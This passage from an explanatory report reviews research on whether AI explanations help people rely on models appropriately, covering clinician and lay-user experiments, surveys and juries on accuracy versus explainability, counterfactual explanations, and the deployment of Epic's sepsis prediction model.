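Their own system names the features, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and shows where each one is. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features typical of the disease. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network, so the researchers could test a clearer kind of explanation without making the diagnoses less accurate. In three rounds, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with both its diagnoses and its explanations.

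The explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the system by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, which could easily be chance. They also agreed with the system slightly more often, and accepted 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses with explanations, compared with 63% without. That increase could be chance too, but there is no sign that the extra trust went mainly to correct diagnoses.

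*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later found a small benefit from explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's advice alone and then with explanations added. Their accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, which is statistically significant. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same images in both rounds, so part of the gain may come from a second look.

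*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such research, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The table compares the average accuracy in all these studies. The dermatologists' figure is balanced accuracy, which weights melanomas and harmless moles equally.

| Participants | No model | Model's advice | Advice and explanation |
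|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, sound model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Clinicians diagnosing melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Dermatologists, 2025 | | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

When a sound model helped, most of the improvement came from the advice itself. The explanation added one to three points, and this gain was not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or for the clinicians in 2024.

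The same review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. More trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too little before, and trust ratings cannot show whether they had. The participants were not medical experts, so doctors might respond differently.

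Machine learning specialists can also misjudge explanations. Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two tools, SHAP and InterpretML's additive models, to look for common faults, and surveyed 197 data scientists. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Jude, 2020), a student's summary of the study, reports that the participants tended to over-trust the tools. Unfaithful explanations cannot fully explain this over-trust, because InterpretML's curves show exactly what the model computes. The pneumonia team could remove the asthma term because doctors looked at the curve and questioned it, whereas a data scientist who was reassured simply by having a plot would leave the term in.

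### A readable model in untrained hands

Most people who use a model's advice have no training in statistics. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether such people benefit from seeing how a simple model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear formula. The formula had two inputs for some people and eight for others. Within each group, some saw how much each input counted, while for others the model was a black box. All versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

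People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input black box, even though they would have done better on average by adopting the formula's estimates. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in the model but did not act on it, which is another reason to measure what people do as well as what they say.

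The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

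The likely reason is information overload, since people studying the formula may not have noticed that the flat was unusual. Two further experiments support this. When people had to make their own estimates before they saw the model, those who could see the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When the researchers added a one-sentence note that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared, so the note helped these users more than seeing the whole model did.

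### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues criticized earlier studies for using models much more accurate than people, which left little for a person to add. For a fairer test, they chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

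Everyone who received advice saw the model's confidence, such as "62.7%", and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentence that most supported the model's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's advice and confidence, which was better than either people or the model did alone. With an explanation added, they scored 88%. The explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. For the reviews, having a person rather than a program choose which words to highlight did not significantly improve the results, so the program's poor choices were probably not the main problem.

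Book reviews were an exception, where explanations helped people overrule the model when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on these reviews themselves, and so learned to be wary of it.

Researchers also tried showing people the best evidence for the opposite answer when the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because someone who rightly distrusts an answer still has to find a better one.

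An explanation can persuade people even if it has no useful content. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "placebic" explanations, which merely look informative. It warns that even accurate explanations can make a biased model seem more trustworthy than it is. Experimenters can test whether an explanation's content matters by giving one group a real explanation and another an empty one. If both groups accept the model's advice equally often, people are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

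### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that a user can accept the model's answer, solve the problem herself or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes the least effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. In many earlier experiments, the explanations did not do this. For instance, if a model estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the total.

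They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn through the maze from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
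|---|---|
| Added the line to small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added the line to large mazes, 50 squares by 50 | Lower |
| Replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right …") | Higher than with the line, about the same as with no explanation |
| Coloured the line blue after it crossed a wall | None observed |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Lower |

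The written directions contained the same information as the blue line, but checking them took much more work. The line made checking almost effortless, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. That group is far too small to prove that overreliance can always fall to zero. But together with the results for bonuses and maze size, this result suggests that people can resist a machine's advice. They check it more when checking is easier or when a mistake has worse consequences.

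Designers can instead force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the model's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that an earlier experiment reduced overreliance this way, but that people also rejected more correct advice. Participants in that experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. So a hospital that chooses software by asking nurses which version they prefer could choose the wrong one.

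A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Few explanations of a model's output prove that the output is right. SHAP could show the bank's loan officer that late payments added 7.5 points to an applicant's risk, but nothing on his screen could show whether she will repay the loan, because that is still in the future. He can still check whether the two late payments were really hers. For predictions about people, then, explanations are more useful for checking inputs and spotting omissions than for checking the prediction itself.

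### Sources, doubts and contradictions in chatbot answers

A language model usually gives reasons with its answers even if nobody asks for them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these reasons explanations. They are meant to support the answer and may not describe how the model produced it. They can still be useful, because a user who can check the facts doesn't need to know how the model produced an answer to find out whether it is true.

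The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and noted what made them trust or doubt it. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, came with an explanation and had links to sources. Everyone saw all the combinations, so the researchers could compare the same people under different conditions.

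Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer comes with an explanation, the user is therefore more likely to accept the mistake and less likely to ask the question that might reveal it.

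Contradictions had the opposite effect. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. For example, a chatbot might answer that Tokyo has hosted more Summer Olympics than Paris, then list two Games in Tokyo and three in Paris. A reader can reject this answer without knowing anything about the Olympics. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally instead of being inserted by the researchers. The questions may have differed in other ways too, so the evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources.

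Contradictions and sources both make mistakes easier to find, which fits the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues. But a link helps only if it leads to a real page that supports the claim, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search tools often gave inaccurate sources. They also mention an experiment in which people rarely clicked on links. If users take a link as a sign of quality without opening it, sources could increase overreliance.

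Chatbots can also show how confident they are by highlighting doubtful parts of an answer or using phrases such as "I'm not certain". Kim and colleagues report that only some of these signals help people rely on the right answers. The results from older kinds of AI are also mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people did well when shown only a confidence percentage. But in the 2024 melanoma study, average trust scores were nearly the same when the system reported high confidence (6.95) and low confidence (6.96).

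A stated probability is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's original confidence scores were unreliable and used other data to correct them before showing them to anyone. A company that skips this step may mislead its users with a precise number. An accurate percentage can tell a user when to look more closely, but she still needs a source or her own knowledge to find the mistake.

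### Averages across hundreds of experiments

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pair in the opening example, which scored 79 when the model alone would have scored 80, is therefore fairly typical. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

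Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first published results cover 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis (*g*) | 2026 meta-analysis (*g*) |
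|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

More capable AI has not removed the problem. If anything, a stronger model raises the standard that the pair has to beat.

Unlike the old analysis, the new one found that people gained more from an AI's help when it gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). This is the most favourable average result so far, but it does not show that explanations improve judgement. The link is reported only for gains over people working alone, and people can make such gains just by deferring more to an AI that outperforms them. The researchers also call the analysis exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

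Dividing a task between people and AI looks more promising. When each handled different parts, the results were better compared with both people alone and the better partner alone. In the older experiments, the person and the AI usually both made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. An explanation then has to help the person judge, case by case, a system that may be better at the task than they are.

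### What the user already knows

A person can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if she knows enough to recognize one. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that pairs outperformed both partners when the person was better than the AI, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

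| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could identify birds could probably also tell when the AI had misidentified one. Most people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI and were likely to introduce errors when they did.

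The 2024 melanoma study supports the same conclusion. Clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate group with plain advice, and their accuracy fell the most when the researchers added explanations. These results weaken the case that explanations can make up for a lack of expertise. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles can easily check a named feature such as "black dots at the edge", but a beginner may see dots wherever the system reports them.

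The time available for checking matters for the same reason. A lawyer can open every source behind a chatbot's answer before she files a document. The triage nurse has only seconds, so she needs an explanation that points to something she can check at the desk, such as "Low score mainly because of normal pulse. Does the patient take a beta blocker?"

### What short experiments leave out

Experimenters can measure overreliance only when a model makes mistakes, so they use models that are often wrong. The simulated AI gave the wrong exit in one maze out of five, and Bansal and colleagues' model got about a third of the logic questions wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a model with such a high error rate. If the triage model makes one serious mistake in 500 patients, a nurse may go days without seeing one, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether she would still be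 checking by then.

Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to adjust their trust, whereas a nurse may never hear what happened to a patient who has left the emergency department.

Participants may also have less information than people at work, and less reason to be careful. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, the researchers suspected that some clinicians had rushed through the questionnaire, and thought that understanding the model would have taken substantial time. The study used invented patients to protect confidentiality, so the clinicians could not see signs of distress or changes in the skin. In the triage case, the nurse might notice that the woman is pale and overrule the score regardless of the explanation. Experiments with written cases could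 therefore underestimate how well professionals catch mistakes, though frequent errors and instant feedback could have the opposite effect.

Nearly all these experiments also end within about an hour. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Both affect whether explanations stay useful. A dermatologist who studies a good explanation every day might become better at recognizing melanoma. But if she stops forming her own opinion first, she may slowly lose the knowledge she needs to catch the system's mistakes.

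## Surveys and interviews on what the public and affected people want

People may want an explanation even if it does not lead to better decisions. Someone refused a loan may feel that the bank owes her a reason, or she may want to know what to do next. Researchers study these wishes by asking people to rate imaginary AI systems, choose between them, or judge how fairly a system has treated someone.

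### Explanation against accuracy in US and UK surveys

For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran six studies in the US and one in the UK, with 2,475 people in total. In the first three studies, participants read about uses of AI ranging from parole reviews to organising photos. They rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) how important it was that the AI was explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The researchers called an AI explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms.

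The average rating was 3.70 in a representative US sample and 3.68 in a British one. Both samples saw the word "understandable" instead. In both countries, people rated explanations as about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. Explanations also mattered more to them when an AI decided who got something scarce, such as a vaccine. The AI's accuracy made little difference. Even for a model that was right 90% of the time, people rated explanations as more than moderately important.

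In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People were therefore more willing to give up an explanation in the same conditions that made it seem most important. This makes sense because high stakes make both mistakes and unexplained refusals worse.

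The lean toward accuracy was slight, however. Among the 1,344 Americans in the larger study, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers) from the midpoint, so a large minority probably leaned the other way. The effect of stakes was also tiny in that study. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may have favoured accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes. Few people would want an AI that was "not at all accurate", however well someone could explain it.

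### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers described three systems: one less accurate than a human expert, with a full explanation; one as accurate as an expert, with a partial explanation; and one more accurate than an expert, with no explanation. Each juror voted for one system in each of four situations.

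| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. Some pointed out that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. One compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order the balls came up.

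In recruitment, jurors thought accuracy mattered less because a job does not necessarily have one best candidate. They also thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, they hoped explanations would help offenders change, and they worried more about biased data. Some doubted that an AI could judge a person's potential to reoffend.

Some of these jurors were therefore questioning whether the accuracy was real more than they were choosing an explanation over it. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a stroke, but a company's records of "good" employees reflect its managers' opinions. One juror gave accuracy less weight in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway".

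The lottery comparison also reflects the winner's perspective. A patient who keeps missing out on a kidney has more reason to ask why than a patient who gets one, and one juror warned that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

The choice of witnesses may also partly explain why jurors voted differently on the medical cases than on the other two. In the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant.

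### Surveys and choice experiments of 2025 and 2026

A much larger survey of patients had the opposite result from the juries. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients chose between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a clear path to its decision, and an AI with "a higher accuracy" whose path nobody could follow. Of those who answered, 70% chose the explainable AI, with shares ranging from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

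The two results are easier to reconcile given how much accuracy each group had to give up for an explanation. The juries' fully explained system was worse than a human expert, whereas the patients' explainable system was still highly accurate, and patients were not told how much better the alternative was. People may well accept a small loss of accuracy for an explanation but not a large one. The jurors had also spent days hearing evidence, while many patients filled in a form in a waiting room.

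In a choice experiment described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, dermatology patients also gave explanations the most weight in their choices, at 26.6% compared with 20.6% for accuracy. But these weights depend on the range of options offered. If the systems differ only slightly in accuracy, accuracy will seem unimportant.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. They set each feature at random, so the design did not build in a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and a system could have both or neither. The table gives each feature's average effect on the chance that people chose a system.

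| Feature | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision instead of the AI | +27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| "Meaningful explanation" | +12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | +6.8 |

An explanation mattered a little less than half as much as the large cut in mistakes. It mattered about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many, which agrees with Nussberger and colleagues' finding that people want explanations from accurate models too. The same was true of the right to a human review. If people wanted reviews only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants value such rights partly for their own sake, but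 acknowledge that people may have doubted that a review would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

The newer studies agree with the older ones that most people want reasons. They disagree about whether reasons matter more than accuracy, and much of that disagreement probably comes from how much accuracy people had to give up in each study. The job seekers' choices also suggest that an employer makes its system less acceptable if it adds explanations but removes the human.

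### Explanations and the sense of fair treatment

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested whether the kind of explanation changes how fair a decision seems. Their participants, all in the UK, read about people to whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or whose bank accounts it had frozen. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation:

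- how much each fact about the person counted for or against them
- how much each fact would have had to differ to change the outcome
- what happened with the most similar past customer
- how often people of the same age, sex or occupation got the same outcome

In one experiment, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation or none, and the kind made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In another, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving a different kind of explanation. This time the ratings clearly differed, and people rated explanations based on a similar customer lowest, especially compared with those that described what would have changed the outcome.

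Interviews with 19 other people suggest why. One objected that an employee should not lose a promotion because a similar colleague had performed badly, since the colleague might have had other problems. The same interviewee liked that a rejected loan applicant was told an extra £2,000 of income would have secured the loan, because this gave him alternatives. Others objected to any prediction from statistics, and a better explanation would not have satisfied them.

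Most refused applicants see one explanation from one lender, so the first experiment is closer to their experience. Someone who applies to several banks is in the same position as the second group.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people judging a loan decision valued both explanations and a way to contest the decision. Adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. In another study they cite, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

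People's sense that they were treated fairly is poor evidence that they were. Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, without any real model, yet the ratings still varied with the wording. Psychologists found much the same with human decisions. In a 1990 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people thought a procedure was fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision.

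People's sense of which facts are fair to use can also mislead them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) cites a study in which models built mainly from facts that people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racially biased. A fact that seems harmless can be closely related to race, and people can't see this from a list of inputs. A company that tests explanations only by asking customers how fair they seem could therefore satisfy its customers while using a discriminatory model.

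### Counterfactual explanations

Binns and colleagues' participants tended to prefer counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving one to everyone a computer makes a decision about, to help them understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Such explanations require no knowledge of the model's inner workings, so a bank can use them with a neural network and keep the network secret.

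Ideally, a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would flip the outcome. To find it, a program looks for an altered set of data *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered data, and *y*′ is the output she needs. The first term grows as the model's output gets further from *y*′, and the second grows as the altered data get further from her real data. The program raises λ, the weight on the first term, step by step until the output is close enough to *y*′.

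A change of one late payment and a change of one dollar are not comparable, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input usually varies:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the bank finds the median income, works out how far each past applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs, which makes the answers easier to read.

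Take the applicant whose risk of default the bank's neural network put at 33%, when the limit was 25%. Suppose the bank tries altered versions of her data and finds that each of these changes alone would bring her risk down to the limit or below:

| Change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls from 38% of income to 35% | 6 points | 0.5 |
| One late payment instead of two | 1 | 1.0 |
| Income rises from $42,000 to $57,000 | $12,000 | 1.25 |
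| 12 years in her job instead of six | 3 years | 2.0 |

The penalty for leaving her data unchanged is λ × (0.33 − 0.25)², or 0.0064λ. The penalty for reducing her debt is 0.5, provided the bank counts any risk at or below 25% as reaching the target. The program therefore selects the debt reduction once λ is above about 78. The bank can then tell her, "We refused you because debt takes 38% of your income. If it had taken 35%, we would have lent to you." She would reach 35% by reducing her debt payments by $1,260 a year, or $105 a month. If she knows debt takes only 30% of her income, she has found a mistake and can contest the decision.

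All four statements in the table are true, but the bank chooses which one she hears. If it mentions only the 12 years in her job, she may give up, even though paying off a little debt would have been enough. The change that is smallest by the formula also may not be the easiest for her to make. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Even then, the advice describes only the current model, which the bank may replace before she applies again.

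Some counterfactual explanations call for impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a cruder measure of distance, the explanations included an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and values for race that did not correspond to anyone. Better scaling and a rule that race must take one of its two recorded values removed these errors. But the explanations for two Black students still gave a higher exam result and being "white" as the conditions for an average score.

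Even possible changes can be misleading, because the formula treats the inputs as independent. In the table, the loan applicant needs an income of $57,000 if nothing else changes. But if her income rises and her debts stay the same, debt takes a smaller share of her income. She now pays $15,960 a year on her debts, which is 35% of her $45,600 income, so a raise of $3,600 would bring that share down to the required level. Telling her that she needs $57,000 would therefore be bad advice, even though it accurately describes the network.

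A counterfactual also cannot show that a rule is just. The advice to the Black students revealed that the network used race, which could help them challenge it. But the white students' explanations came from the same network and did not mention race, so an explanation with nothing objectionable in it doesn't show that the model is fair. To find discrimination, Wachter and colleagues recommend statistical analysis of many decisions, which an auditor or regulator can do but a single applicant cannot.

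### What stated preferences can show

Surveys are good evidence that people want reasons, and the juries' discussions show what people want them for. Surveys are weaker evidence of how people would act. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian choice experiment, warns that hypothetical choices may not reflect true preferences, since patients are unlikely to face such a choice in practice. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which readers of a news service said they wanted explanations for its recommendations, but did not open more articles when they got explanations.

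Choices seem to be more informative than general statements. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that AI agents predicted a person's decisions better when they saw the person's earlier choices than when they read the person's description of their preferences. Two well-chosen questions were enough for equal accuracy. This is a reason to give more weight to the job seekers' choices than to ratings on a five-point scale, although those choices were hypothetical too.

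The larger problem is that many of these studies told people they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues concede that they assumed this trade-off and that simple models sometimes do equally well. People's preference for the unexplained system therefore doesn't show that they would accept opacity in a hospital where it brings no gain in accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues mention officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" after it had put administrators ahead of frontline health workers for Covid-19 vaccines. The algorithm was a fairly simple handwritten formula.

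Where a trade-off does exist, researchers could tell respondents how large it is. In the earlier loan example, a readable model that was two AUC points worse made about 41 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. Researchers would learn more about what people want by asking whether they would accept those extra mistakes in exchange for reasons the bank could check than by offering them a slider between perfect accuracy and none.

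## What happened when systems were deployed

US hospitals have used a sepsis warning from the software company Epic since 2018, and the city of Amsterdam tried a model for screening welfare applications in 2023. Both models were of a kind that specialists can read, but they disappointed the organisations that used them. The hospitals knew too little about how well the warning would work on their own patients. Amsterdam tested its model at length and opened nearly all its records, but the model still proved biased.

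### Epic's sepsis warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Treatment has to start quickly, but early signs such as a racing heart also occur in many other illnesses. Epic's model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

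Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis prediction model. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Outsiders had little to check that figure against, because nobody had published an independent test.

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team published one in the journal JAMA Internal Medicine. The team took 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital and left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had already stepped in. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the stays divided like this:

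| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions gives the same figures. The model flagged 843 patients who had sepsis, but doctors were already treating most of them in time. Only 183 of them, or 7% of all the sepsis cases, had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of these 183.

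A clinician told MedCity News (2021) about a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and sped up his heart. Two or three times a day, the record system displayed a prompt about whether he was septic. The clinician thought the prompts distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check more patients. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, which a higher threshold would have reduced. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more than the 67%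 of cases missed in the study.

Differences in what each side counted explain the gap better. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score can rise because a doctor has already spotted the problem. A test that counts such scores as predictions overstates how well the model predicts sepsis early. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before any treatment or medical test.

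#### Reading the formula or testing it locally

This first version was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small, a formula that a hospital statistician could read. Epic told reporters that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Researchers without a customer's access could not see the inputs, but if Epic's claim is true, a specialist at any of these hospitals could have seen antibiotics among them and questioned their use, as doctors questioned the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

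Reading the formula would have raised the suspicion, but it would not have shown a hospital how badly the model would do on its own wards. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. One reason, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This effect depends on each hospital's patients, so nobody can work it out from the model's weights.

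Published local tests would therefore have helped buyers more than a published formula. The formula is most useful after a test goes badly, for finding out why. A local test is also fairly safe, since a hospital can store the scores without showing them to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, did this with the model's second version before deciding whether to use it.

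#### A more accurate and less readable successor

Epic released that second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees, which are much harder to read, and adopted an international clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals could now adjust the model using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The ranges run from the worst site to the best.

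| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. This is the clearest recent example of a deployed system improving as it became more opaque. But the opacity may not have caused the improvement, because Epic changed the definition, the training data and the type of model together. An additive model trained on local records with the same definition might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

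The new alerts were already live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because recorded sepsis did not become more common.

Local testing is still necessary. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients had no usable score because they met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

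In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied to the same scores. Under the definition Epic used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89. It fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only the scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The model's scores still seem to depend partly on doctors' suspicions, though less than the old model's did.

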